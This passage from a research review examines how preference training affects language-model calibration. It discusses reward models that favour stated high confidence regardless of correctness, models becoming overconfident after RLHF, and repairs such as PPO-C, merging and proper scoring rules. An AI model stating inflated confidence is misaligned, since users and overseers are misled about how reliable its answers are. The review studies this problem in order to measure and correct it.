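Suppose first that the reward gap is proportional to the starting log-odds, perhaps because raters like familiar answers and a base model gives familiar answers high probability. If the gap is $1.5\beta$ times the log-odds, training multiplies the log-odds by 2.5, and a probability of 0.70 becomes 0.89. Temperature scaling, which divides log-probabilities by one number, undoes this completely. A temperature of 2.5 restores every answer in every context. (Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired an RLHF model with this temperature.)

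Now suppose that the reward equals the answer's chance of being right, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. An answer at 0.70 has a reward of 0.70 and its rival has 0.30, so training adds 4 to the log-odds and the probability becomes 0.992. In another domain the reward model might respond only half as strongly to correctness. Training then adds 2, and 0.70 becomes 0.945. In the table, the number in brackets is the temperature that would restore the starting probability:

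| Starting probability | Gap proportional to log-odds | Reward equal to chance of being right | Same reward at half strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.73 (2.5) | 0.917 (5.9) | 0.803 (3.5) |
| 0.70 | 0.89 (2.5) | 0.992 (5.7) | 0.945 (3.4) |
| 0.90 | 0.996 (2.5) | 0.99996 (4.6) | 0.998 (2.8) |

When the reward equals the chance of being right, no single temperature calibrates the model even within one domain, and the error is larger when a temperature fitted in one domain is used in another. For example, applying a temperature of 5.7, fitted where the reward is strong, to a domain where the reward is weak would lower a confidence of 0.945 to 0.62 and so make an overconfident model underconfident.

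The reward here is entirely accurate about the truth and still ruins the calibration. The average reward on such a question is $0.70\,\pi(A) + 0.30\,\pi(B)$, which is highest when the model always answers A. The same fault appears in the improper scoring rule where a forecaster's score is the probability they placed on the actual outcome. Only the penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the trained model from always answering A.

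Training preserves the ranking of answers by probability better than it preserves the probabilities themselves. Within each column of the table, an answer with a higher starting probability still ends up higher, so AUROC within a domain would not change. Between domains, the ranking can reverse. An answer that started at 0.80 under the half-strength reward ends at 0.988, while one that started at 0.70 under the full-strength reward ends at 0.992.

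### Answer probabilities before and after training

The best-known measurement comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compares the pretrained GPT-4 with the version trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Both versions answered a subset of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and their confidence was measured as the probability they gave each answer letter. ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after PPO.

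A loss of accuracy probably doesn't explain the change. OpenAI found that the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, although its report gives no accuracy for this subset of MMLU. The ECEs also count all four letters for each question, not just the model's choice, so they aren't comparable with most others. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the data or training method, so it is hard to say how much of the worsening in calibration came from human preferences.

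The same pattern appears in an open model. *DiCal* (2026) reports that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B is well calibrated on MMLU and that several post-trained versions are significantly overconfident.

Part of the difference may come from the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier work tested instruction-tuned models only in that format. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that these models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by a user. A before-and-after comparison that also changes the format can't separate this effect from the effect of training.

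Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model favors one answer more strongly than raters did. The formula for the optimum shows how this can happen. If the starting model gives two answers equal probability and raters choose one of them 73% of the time, a reward model fitted to those choices scores that answer one point higher than the other. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimum then puts 99.995% of the probability on that answer. Xiao and colleagues argue that the collapse spreads to multiple-choice questions, where a model puts almost all its probability on one letter even when that letter is wrong.

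They measured the probabilities that four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters assigned to answer letters. Three of the models had been trained with DPO, and they list the fourth, Vicuna, as an RLHF model. ECE ranged from 0.142 to 0.201 on a mixture of general, medical and science questions. They deliberately chose badly calibrated models, so these results don't show how common poor calibration is. They left out the official Llama-3.1-8B, which had decent calibration in their tests.

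To repair the models, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned them on 3,000 questions with the right letter as the target. They compared this with a single temperature fitted to each model. They then tested both on new questions from the same mixture and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that was not part of the repair:

| Model | Same mixture: original | Temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: original | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
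| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

All the figures are ECEs. The fitted temperature carried over well for Vicuna and about as well as fine-tuning for the Tulu model. For OLMo, it removed 57% of the error on the original mixture but only 12% on ARC-Challenge. So a single temperature can sometimes nearly undo the distortion everywhere, but not always. The comparison is slightly confounded because all four models were more accurate on ARC-Challenge, and ECE depends on accuracy.

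Fine-tuning lowered ECE on both sets for all four models. It also preserved most of what preference training had achieved. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model's responses to the original's between 46% and 62% of the time. The fine-tuning uses log loss and known right answers, with no human preferences, so its success fits the view that calibration comes from proper scoring. It doesn't prove that preference collapse caused the problem, since training on right answers could reduce overconfidence from any source.

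A model can have low ECE without being accurate. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model only to reduce calibration error, its ECE was close to zero, but its accuracy fell to 25%, the same as random guessing on four options.

### How reward models score stated confidence

The evidence so far concerns answer probabilities, which most users never see. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the confidence that models state in their responses, on a scale from 0 to 10, and examined whether the reward model makes them overconfident.

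They used nearly 3,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models in which each pair has a preferred and a rejected answer. They attached a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and checked which version received the higher reward. Two of the models below are ordinary reward models. The third, Tulu 2, was trained with DPO and has no separate reward model, but the formula for the optimum can be solved for the reward that its training implies, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

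| Share of pairs in which | ArmoRM | Llama-3 reward model | Tulu 2 (DPO) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the preferred answer wins, with no confidence stated | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| high confidence beats low, on the same preferred answer | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| high confidence beats low, on the same rejected answer | 87% | 94% | 59% |
| the rejected answer with high confidence beats the preferred one with low | 59% | 52% | 36% |

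The two ordinary reward models gave higher rewards to answers that stated confidence, almost regardless of their quality. This was often enough to change which answer scored higher. The bias was much weaker in the DPO model.

This doesn't show that human raters prefer a stated confidence of 9 out of 10 to a stated 2. Leng and colleagues note that preference data rarely include stated confidence, so the reward models were scoring an unfamiliar format. They may have generalized from a preference for assertive prose in their training data. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters do reward confident fluency and penalize admitted uncertainty, but it offers no new measurements.

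The next question is whether the bias reaches the trained model. Leng and colleagues started from SFT versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and trained them with PPO. They tested stated confidence on six question sets, with direct answers and with step-by-step reasoning, which makes 24 before-and-after comparisons. They also trained each model with two modified versions of PPO, called PPO-M and PPO-C. These are the results for Llama-3-8B with step-by-step reasoning:

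| Question set | Accuracy, SFT → PPO | ECE, SFT | ECE, PPO | ECE, PPO-M | ECE, PPO-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 55% → 74% | 0.437 | 0.257 | 0.191 | 0.155 |
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 86% → 88% | 0.094 | 0.086 | 0.039 | 0.018 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 71% → 74% | 0.193 | 0.177 | 0.156 | 0.117 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 42% → 41% | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.428 | 0.329 |
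| Counting objects | 54% → 63% | 0.455 | 0.365 | 0.286 | 0.253 |
| Professional knowledge (MMLU) | 42% → 46% | 0.464 | 0.431 | 0.433 | 0.380 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell, meaning calibration improved, in 13 of the 24 comparisons, including 9 of the 12 for Llama-3-8B.

Accuracy explains much of this. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE; otherwise, the sum is an upper limit. Assuming the Llama model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence on grade-school math rose from 98.5% to 99.6%, and its ECE fell only because it got many more problems right. The sum of accuracy and ECE rose in all 24 comparisons, by about 1 percentage point on average.

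PPO raised stated confidence very consistently, but only by a small amount. By the same calculation, the SFT models' stated confidence already averaged between 86% and almost 100%, and most of their overconfidence was present before any reinforcement learning.

The small effect may understate what the bias can do, because ordinary PPO used no prompts that asked for a confidence score, so there were no scores for the reward model to favor. In a control experiment, Leng and colleagues kept the same reward models but asked for a score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. With direct answers, the Llama model's AUROC was then between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six question sets, compared with 0.52 to 0.61 after SFT. Its confidence scores had discriminated only weakly between right and wrong answers after SFT, and this training removed nearly all of that discrimination. This is the most direct evidence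 that a biased reward can erase the information in stated confidence.

### Repairing the reward

For PPO-M, Leng and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model to give a higher reward for high confidence than for low confidence on preferred answers, and the reverse on rejected ones. After this, the Llama-3 reward model gave low confidence the higher reward on 62% of rejected answers, up from 6%.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how the algorithm uses it. It removes the confidence score from the response, computes the reward $\hat{r}$ of the answer itself, and compares that with a running average $\bar{r}$ of recent rewards. The final reward is

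$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the reward of an answer that is better than average and lowers the reward of one that is worse. Neither repair needs to know which answers are correct, because both use the preferences or the reward model as a measure of quality.

Compared with ordinary PPO, PPO-M had a lower ECE in 23 of the 24 comparisons and PPO-C had a lower ECE in all 24. Accuracy and scores on two benchmarks of chat quality stayed about the same. These improvements came from changing the reward while keeping the reinforcement learning algorithm, so RLHF does not have to produce the worst overconfidence.

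But the repaired models still weren't calibrated globally. AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.70, so stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. Average confidence also didn't follow the difficulty of the questions. With PPO-C and step-by-step reasoning, the Llama model was right on 87% of the science trivia and 44% of the professional questions. Adding ECE to accuracy gives upper bounds of 89% and 82% on its average confidence. Its excellent ECE of 0.018 on the trivia is due in large part to the questions being easy.

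Leng and colleagues also applied the idea behind PPO-M to DPO, starting from a DPO version of Mistral-7B. This worked better. AUROC improved in all 12 comparisons, reaching 0.76 on science trivia, and ECE fell in 11.

A control in that experiment counts against the view that preference training always rewards confidence. Further ordinary DPO on the same pairs of answers, without confidence scores, lowered ECE in all 12 comparisons. On science trivia with direct answers, ECE fell from 0.085 to 0.015 even though accuracy slipped from 89.2% to 88.4%, so the model must have become less confident. Preference tuning can evidently lower stated confidence as well as raise it, depending on the data.

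### Could raters who check facts teach calibrated hedging?

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 suggests that raters can influence how much a model hedges. OpenAI reports that RLHF can make models hedge too much on harmless requests, and that unwanted behavior can arise when instructions to raters are too vague. It might therefore help to ask raters to check every answer and to prefer confident wording when the answer is right and hedged wording when it is wrong.

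Preference training can make a model overconfident even when every rater is careful and honest. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a class of questions, and neither it nor the reward model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Raters compare two versions of each answer, one stating 70% confidence and one stating 100%. They check the facts and choose the 100% version only when the answer is right, so they choose it in 70% of the pairs. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the 100% version about 0.85 points higher, and reinforcement learning then pushes the model toward stating 100%.

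A choice between two answers doesn't record how much better one is than the other. Under the Brier score, raising confidence from 70% to 100% improves the score by 0.09 when the answer is right and worsens it by 0.51 when the answer is wrong. A wrong answer at 100% should therefore count almost six times as much as a right one, but in pairwise data each choice counts once. To capture this difference, raters would have to report how strongly they prefer one version, on a scale that matches a proper scoring rule. The training would then resemble scoring the model directly with such a rule, and the human preference would add little.

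PPO-C has a similar limitation. Its reward is linear in stated confidence, so the model always gets the most reward by stating 10 for an answer of above-average expected quality and 0 for one below average, never an intermediate number such as 7. PPO-M trains the reward model to favor high or low confidence, but not to distinguish how high the confidence should be. Both methods can correct a bias toward confidence without making the stated numbers match how often answers are correct.

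A reward that uses the correct answers can still encourage overconfidence if its formula is wrong. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes adding a penalty to the RLHF reward equal to the absolute difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This penalty is 1 minus the probability placed on the actual outcome, so it rewards overconfidence, just like the improper rule that rewards that probability. Squaring the difference fixes this, because the penalty then becomes the Brier score. The paper itself raises the more practical problem that open-ended answers usually have no correctness label. Raters who check facts could supply some of those labels, at considerable expense.

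So the case against RLHF is different for stated confidence and for answer probabilities. Much of the problem with stated confidence comes from what the reward favors, and Leng and colleagues showed that changing the reward helps. The problem with answer probabilities comes from maximizing reward at all. In the illustration where 0.70 became 0.992, the reward already equaled the chance of being right, which is the best that fact-checking raters could provide when nobody can tell in advance which answers are right. Reducing the damage to answer probabilities takes either a larger $\beta$, which also limits everything else RLHF can change, or further training with a proper loss, like the fine-tuning that Xiao and colleagues used.

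## The view that calibration survives and only its expression changes

Preference training might leave a model's knowledge of its own reliability intact and change only what the model writes. On this view, pretraining gives a model a broad sense of which answers are likely to be right, RLHF distorts the readouts of that sense, and a researcher can recover the original calibration by choosing or correcting the readout well. This is a special case of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Laubrock (2026) describes in *Represented but misread* as the idea that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining and later training mainly teaches it a format and a style. If the view is right, an RLHF model should be about as globally calibrated as its base model when its confidence is read properly.

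Even a base model's calibration depends on how the question is asked. The 52-billion-parameter model that Kadavath and colleagues tested was well calibrated on hard logic problems and on questions about common misconceptions when the prompt listed lettered answer options. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", both its accuracy and its calibration got worse, because it chose that option too rarely. So a chatbot may have inherited some of its miscalibration from pretraining.

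Correcting a model's confidence with labeled answers can make it look as if calibration survived when it did not. Suppose RLHF has erased all of a model's information about its own reliability, so that it states 95% confidence in every answer but is right on only 60%. A few hundred labeled answers provide enough information to replace 95% with 60%, which lowers expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.35 to about zero. Better evidence that calibration survived would be confidence that still ranks right answers above wrong ones within a context, or a correction that works in contexts other than those it was fitted on.

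### One temperature for three tests

The classic evidence is a short experiment in the same paper. Kadavath and colleagues took an RLHF model, trained from their own base models to be helpful and harmless, and plotted its accuracy against its answer probabilities on three evaluations. The model looked very badly calibrated, but dividing its log-probabilities by 2.5 on every evaluation largely fixed all three curves.

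A single temperature can correct a model's calibration on three tests only if the model is miscalibrated in a similar way on all of them. On a question with two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns a probability of 99% into 86% and one of 80% into 64%. For this to work, answers at 99% must be right about 86% of the time on each test, and answers at 80% about 64% of the time. A model whose confidence no longer tracked its accuracy on one of the tests would not meet that condition. The temperature can be tuned to fit one test, but the same value must then also fit the other two. If it does, the simplest explanation is that training sharpened the model's probabilities by a similar factor everywhere.

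They also pointed to earlier tests of gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. But they called their own work a "quick experiment" and reported curves without error figures. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning "might distort calibration in ways that cannot be remedied in this way".

*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) applied the same temperature of 2.5 to Llama-2-Chat 70B, a later RLHF model. A single temperature for all tasks was a strong baseline, but the best temperature could differ greatly between tasks. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' results, in which fitted temperatures carried over to new science questions well for Vicuna but poorly for OLMo 2.

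He and colleagues also fitted a separate temperature for each task, using only five labeled examples. Fitting it to the right answers was unreliable and worsened calibration on one set of science questions. The only method that improved calibration on every task was fitting it so that the chat model's probabilities matched the base model's. This suggests that the tuned model stays fairly close to a sharpened copy of its base model within a task, but that the amount of sharpening varies between tasks. This is weaker evidence for a surviving signal than the three curves, because lower average confidence would reduce ECE even if the ranking had become less accurate.

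### Uncertainty about the answer and about the format

Part of what looks like a change in confidence is a change in how a model starts its reply. He and colleagues write the probability of a response $y$ to a question $x$ as

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x),$$

where $F$ is the format of the response, such as starting with an answer letter. The first factor is uncertainty about the answer and the second is uncertainty about the format.

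A base model might have a 40% chance of starting its answer with a letter and, when it does, pick (B) 70% of the time, so its raw probability for (B) is 28%. If (B) is right on 70% of such questions, the model looks badly underconfident, although its choice between the answers is calibrated. He and colleagues found this pattern in base Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Five worked examples in the prompt brought the probability of starting with a letter close to 1, and the models were then well calibrated.

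Ideally, training on human preferences would have the same effect as the five examples, raising the 40% to 100% and leaving the 70% unchanged. In the models tested, it changed both numbers. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training each raised confidence in the answer whether or not accuracy improved, and worked examples in the prompt barely helped the finished chat models.

They then showed that the two changes can be separated. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether two questions were duplicates, with answers in the form "(A)", and tested it on MMLU. When the training loss covered only the opening parenthesis, the model learned the format and kept roughly the accuracy and calibration that the base model had with five examples. When the loss covered the letter, the model became overconfident on MMLU. The training used correct answers and no human preferences,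 so even supervised training with log loss can damage calibration outside a narrow training task.

The experiment supports the modest claim that a preference about format need not reduce calibration. It counts against the stronger claim that ordinary preference training changes only expression, because confidence in the answers rose too. The result is also hard to extend to open-ended replies, where no single token separates the format from the answer.

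### The probability of saying yes

OpenAI's graph of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning shows the probability that GPT-4 gives each answer letter, but is easy to misread as showing the confidence it states. Suppose a model's internal estimate is that A has an 80% chance of being right and B has 20%. If a person wants one answer, the model should always answer A, because answering A only 80% of the time would lower accuracy from 80% to 68%. But a model that always answers A gives it a probability of 100%, so a calibration graph shows the model as overconfident by 20 points, even though its estimate is still 80%. Similarly, when a model has to answer yes or no, the probability that it says yes depends on its policy for answering and need not equal its estimate that yes is correct.

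In a pretrained model the two are usually close, because the model imitates the spread of answers it expects to find in text. One reply to the argument is that RLHF could have kept them close. If its reward amounted to a proper loss on factual questions, a model would do best by giving yes the probability that yes is right, so training would directly reward calibrated answer probabilities. Raters can judge little about a bare yes or no except whether it is correct, so one might expect the reward to approximate such a loss.

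Human feedback does not reward calibrated answer probabilities, even if every rater is right, because a model still earns the most reward on average by always giving the likelier answer. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number lets the reward model score that confidence, but a reward learned from comparisons is still a poor substitute for a proper scoring rule.

The argument also leaves part of OpenAI's graph unexplained. A model that always gave the more likely answer would have probabilities only near 0% and 100%. GPT-4 still had intermediate probabilities after training, and they were much better calibrated between 10% and 40% than between 60% and 90%. The penalty for moving away from the starting model can account for the intermediate values, but it less clearly explains why the high ones were worse calibrated.

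So a model whose answer probabilities are poorly calibrated may have either kept or lost its self-knowledge, and telling which requires a second measure of its confidence.

### Asking the model

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried the obvious second readout and asked five chatbots how confident they were. They used 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science questions and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. Several of the chatbots did not reveal their token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated answer probabilities from the agreement among ten samples. For stated confidence, it generally helped to ask for several guesses with a probability for each and to take the likeliest. The table compares the ECE of agreement with the ECE of stated confidence when the prompt asked for four guesses:

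| Model | Trivia: agreement | Trivia: stated | Science: agreement | Science: stated | TruthfulQA: agreement | TruthfulQA: stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.065 | 0.451 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.445 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.432 | 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.409 | 0.274 |
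| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.105 | 0.405 | 0.231 |

Stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the models' answer probabilities in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and in 12 when the models gave only a single guess. The study used no fine-tuning to make the stated numbers calibrated, so the result fits the idea that RLHF models retain an estimate of how likely they are to be right, which their answer probabilities exaggerate.

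Much of the gain was in the overall level of confidence, though. Tian and colleagues fitted a temperature to each readout and computed the Brier score, where lower is better. For GPT-4, agreement and stated confidence then did about equally well on trivia (0.077 and 0.081) and science (0.186 and 0.185), but stated confidence was still much better on TruthfulQA (0.245, against 0.362 for agreement). For Claude 1, agreement did better on both trivia and science. So on ordinary factual questions, the sampled answers contained roughly as much information about correctness as the stated numbers, which is decent evidence that answer probabilities still carry some of that information after RLHF.

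In another of their methods, the models chose a phrase such as "likely" or "almost certain", and the researchers converted it to a number. GPT-3.5 Turbo's ECE on TruthfulQA was 0.306 when they took the numbers from a survey of people, and 0.125 when they used the accuracy that each phrase had on other labeled questions. The model's choice of phrases was the same in both cases, so the lower error came from the labels.

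Later results have been less kind to stated confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using MMLU. These are the average ECEs across the six:

| Readout | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
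| Probability of "true" for a proposed answer | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The stated percentages look far worse here than in the 2023 study, partly because the scoring is different. The researchers asked about each of the four options in turn and scored all four replies, so a model that stated high confidence in wrong options did very badly. Tian and colleagues scored only the answer the model chose.

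The comparison between base and tuned models is more informative, since both faced the same scoring. The tuned version of every model had a higher ECE, with or without the chat format, whether the researchers measured confidence by the probability of "true", a stated percentage or a phrase. If tuning had distorted only the probabilities of answer letters, asking the models for their confidence should have avoided the damage. The base models' stated percentages were also poor, so GPT-4's fairly good stated numbers probably came from more than calibration left over from pretraining. These results don't isolate the effect of human feedback, because the tuned models had gone through several kinds of training.

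### Answers presented as the model's own

The same paper describes an easy way to change a chatbot's confidence without changing its weights. The researchers gave a model a question and one of the options, and asked how likely that option was to be right. They put the option either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had chosen it, or in the user's message.

The six open models were more confident in answers presented as their own, by an average of 16 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", 18 by stated percentages and 27 by phrases. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. Moving the answer to the user's message also lowered the open models' ECE by an average of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26.

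This shows that part of the overconfidence comes from the conversational setting, because the weights, the question and the answer are the same. It is weaker evidence that the model has an underlying calibrated estimate. Only one option in four is right, so the average confidence per option should be 25%. Depending on the readout, the actual average was between 49% and 79% for answers presented as the model's own, and between 34% and 61% for answers presented as the user's. When confidence is that much too high, almost any change that lowers it will lower ECE, whether or not it improves the ranking.

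*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports mixed evidence on the ranking. Confidence in right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in both versions. But the models gave some wrong answers almost no confidence when a user proposed them, and up to 60% when the same answers appeared as their own. In those cases, the models could evidently recognize an error that their usual readout did not show. Kim and Kang's results suggest caution about relying on this, because stated confidence in their tests barely distinguished right answers from plausible wrong ones when the answers came from outside the model.

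### Putting the old weights back

A developer who has both versions of a model can also mix them. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, interpolated between the weights of base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which requires no further training and no labels. For Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, they measured calibration on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, and obedience to explicit instructions on a separate test:

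| Weight on the tuned model | Accuracy | ECE | Instructions followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% |
| 1 (tuned model) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% |

An even mix was more accurate than either the base model or the tuned model and had half the tuned model's ECE. A mix with 10% of the base model's weight followed instructions almost as well as the tuned model and was somewhat better calibrated. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were better still. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, a mix with 10% base weight matched the tuned model's accuracy and cut ECE from 0.198 to 0.074.

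The method reduces safety. On a toxicity test where higher scores are better, the same 10% of base weight lowered Gemma's score from 86.4 to 58.2. The base model scored 43.2.

Merging has a practical advantage over temperature scaling because it needs no labeled questions for each task. But its success is weak evidence about whether calibration survives inside the tuned model. Merging puts back part of the calibrated base model, so ECE should fall even if tuning had destroyed all of the original signal. In the Gemma example, the even mix has an ECE of 0.265, close to 0.279, the midpoint between its two parents' ECEs. Hu and colleagues also tested finished models whose tuning combined several methods, so their results don't show how much of the lost calibration was due to training on human preferences.

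### Training a better translation

If a model holds an estimate that it expresses badly, a little training on expression should help a lot. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer factual questions and then state a confidence $p$. The reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} 2p - p^2 & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ -p^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

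If an answer has probability $a$ of being right and the model states confidence $p$, the expected reward is $2ap - p^2$, which is highest at $p = a$. The reward is therefore a proper scoring rule, and it depends on correctness instead of human preferences. In the calibration test, expected calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

They also compared the training with simpler repairs on five sets of factual questions:

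| Method | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence above 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| One temperature | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| A temperature that varies with the input | 0.166 | 53.4% |
| Training with the scoring rule | 0.036 | 3.2% |

Applying a single temperature removed only about half of the error. Unlike the answer probabilities in the 2022 experiment, this model's stated confidence therefore had errors beyond uniform exaggeration.

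Guo and colleagues argue that the training left the model's internal representation mostly alone and improved how the model translated a signal already there into a number. They tracked the model's internal state at the point where it writes its confidence. Before training, this state led to a high number for right and wrong answers alike, but afterward it led to low numbers for many of the wrong ones. The training hardly changed the model's predictions at other points in the response. Centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs, also stayed close to its maximum of 1 in every layer.

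That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The reward for confidence applies to the stated number, so we would expect the change to be concentrated there even if the model had learned a new rule for producing it. Laubrock cautions that the usual version of the similarity measure is biased upward when there are few examples relative to the size of the internal state, so values near 1 are weak evidence that two representations are the same. Most importantly, the drop in ECE came from training on thousands of correctness signals. It shows that a model can learn to state calibrated confidence on factual questions, which could happen whether or not a calibrated estimate had survived earlier training.

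### Looking for the signal inside the model

Probes come closer to testing this view directly. In the small instruction-tuned models studied in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, probes separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did. Fitting a probe takes labels, but labels alone can't produce a good ranking of new questions, so the activations must contain information about correctness that stated confidence leaves out. This doesn't establish whether the information is the same as before tuning, or whether any was lost.

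Laubrock ran a similar before-and-after test on other judgments, namely whether a text was written by a person or an AI and whether a statement was true. In six model families, the log-odds of the answers about authorship varied much more after post-training, as expected if post-training sharpened the probabilities. But the answers also became worse on average at ranking AI texts above human ones. A change in temperature can't explain that, because rescaling the log-odds on a two-option question doesn't change their order. Laubrock traced this change stage by stage in two of the families and found that, on summaries of textbook chapters, the ranking got worse during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

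Probes fitted to one version of a model, base or tuned, worked almost as well on the other when they used the model's internal state as it processed the text. They transferred much less well in the later layers at the position where the model produces its answer. In four of the six model families, on at least one set of texts, even a probe fitted to the tuned model recovered less information there than one fitted to the base model.

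Post-training could also improve how well a model's answers reflect the information it holds internally. Probes on several base models perfectly separated true from false negated statements, even though the models' own answers were poor. Supervised fine-tuning largely corrected those answers.

These judgments bear on calibration only by analogy, because they are not confidence in a model's own answers. Still, they show that a tuned model can retain information in one place and lose some of it in another. The equivalent test for confidence would be to fit a probe for correctness on a base model, then apply it without new labels to a version that differs only in preference training.

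## The view that trained calibration holds only near the training data

A model trained to report its confidence might learn to detect when it is about to make a mistake, or it might learn only its track record by subject, for example that it is good at anatomy and bad at multiplying large numbers. That track record would help only on the subjects it covers.

There is good reason to expect confidence training to produce calibration that holds only near the training data. Its labels show how the model did on particular questions, and a model can predict them by learning which topics and question types it tends to get wrong. The loss rewards a more general skill only as far as that skill helps on the training questions. RLHF should do no better, because a comparison between two answers carries much less information about correctness than a direct label does. This claim about RLHF is an inference,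 since the experiments on this view used supervised training or rewards for correctness, not human preferences.

### A question the model reliably gets wrong

Suppose a model has to pick the capital of Australia from Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. It gives Sydney 97% of its probability and each of the others 1%. If asked a hundred times, it would answer Sydney about 97 times, so its answers are very consistent, but its accuracy on this question is 1%.

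Output consistency measures how concentrated the answers are on one option, whether or not that option is right. For a question with $M$ options and probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, one common definition is

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j} p_j \log p_j.$$

It is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts everything on one option. With four options, it compares with accuracy as follows:

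| The model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 97% on the right answer, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 50% on the right answer, 50% on one wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |
| 97% on one wrong answer, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Consistency is a decent guide to accuracy in every row except the last. A model that knows a subject is consistent because it keeps choosing the right answer, but a model that firmly believes something false is just as consistent.

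A predictor trained with squared error does best by predicting the model's average accuracy across the questions it can't tell apart. If it can detect only consistency, and 90% of answers this concentrated are right, it will predict about 0.87 for all of them. That prediction is close for the right answers but 86 points too high for Sydney. To do better, the predictor needs information about the model's mistakes, such as a tendency to confuse capitals with largest cities. It can learn this from labels, but what it learns applies only to questions similar to the ones in training.

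### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tested which of these signals a model learns. They trained each of ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict its accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it. They measured accuracy as the probability that the original model gave to the right option. For each model, they trained a small add-on and a probe on the last layer together, using squared error as the loss.

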